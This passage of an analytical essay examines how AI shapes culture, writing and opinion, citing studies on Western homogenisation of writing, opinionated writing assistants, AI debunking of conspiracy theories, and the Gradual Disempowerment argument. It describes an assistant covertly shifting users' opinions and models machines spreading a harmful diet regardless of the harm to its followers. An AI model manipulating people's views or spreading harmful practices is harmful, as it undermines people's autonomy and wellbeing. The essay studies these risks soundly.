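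AI can also make one culture's writing more like another's. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues compared 118 Indians and Americans who wrote about subjects such as food and festivals, with or without an AI that completed their sentences. They report that the suggestions saved the Americans more effort and moved the Indians' writing towards American styles. Nobody had told the system to promote American culture, but it had presumably learned from more American text.

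Machines can affect what people think as well as how they write. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. These people tended to argue for that side, and a survey found that their own opinions had shifted the same way. The survey came straight after the task, so the effect may not have lasted.

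Other kinds of influence do last, and some are welcome. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello and colleagues had more than 2,000 Americans talk with GPT-4 about a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 used evidence to argue against it. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. But the method's value depends on who chooses which beliefs the machine argues against.

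Machines may be changing speech too. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues (2024) studied about 280,000 YouTube videos of academic talks and found that speakers used words ChatGPT favours, such as "delve", more often after its release. The speakers had apparently picked up a habit from a machine, possibly without noticing.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues connect cultural change to power by extending their argument about economies and states to culture, which has also depended on people to invent it, pass it on and live by it. A practice that ruins its followers therefore tends to die out. If machines produce and spread more of the culture, this protection against harmful practices weakens.

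A simple model of a harmful diet shows why. Suppose each follower persuades k new people a month and gives up after T months, because the diet makes her ill. If machines also win over m new people a month, the number of followers settles at

H = m / (1/T − k)

provided that k is less than 1/T. If followers last two months and each persuades 0.3 people a month, the diet dies out when m is zero, because the average follower recruits only 0.6 people before she quits. If machines persuade another 1,000 people every month, 5,000 people will be on the diet at any time, however ill it makes them. Companies already spread harmful habits by advertising them, of course. But advertisers need living customers who can pay, and under full automation a machine might not.

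The main reply is that people choose what to imitate. The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020) that people are much harder to persuade than commonly believed. They compare what they hear with what they already think, and consider who is speaking and what that person has to gain. In his view, most propaganda and advertising does little to change existing opinions.

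*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* (Brinkmann and others, 2022) gives the reply some support. In its experiment, chains of participants solved puzzles, each learning from the solution before theirs, and the researchers sometimes put an algorithm into the chain. The person right after the algorithm did better, but the benefit soon disappeared down the chain. People passed on the solutions that came naturally to them and dropped the machine's better ones. In that case, being selective about what to copy left them with worse solutions, but the result also shows that a machine's idea doesn't take over simply because it is available.

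This reply has two limits. It works best when people know that they are being influenced, but the Indian writers could accept one convenient phrase at a time without deciding to sound American. It also assumes that people already have opinions and habits to compare the machine's suggestions with. Adults who grew up among human storytellers have plenty, but a child whose tutor, favourite author and best friend are all the same system may have very few, and she will be testing each suggestion against something the system taught her earlier. Parents who wanted to avoid this could copy Gukesh's coach and let children develop their own tastes before introducing them to the machine's.
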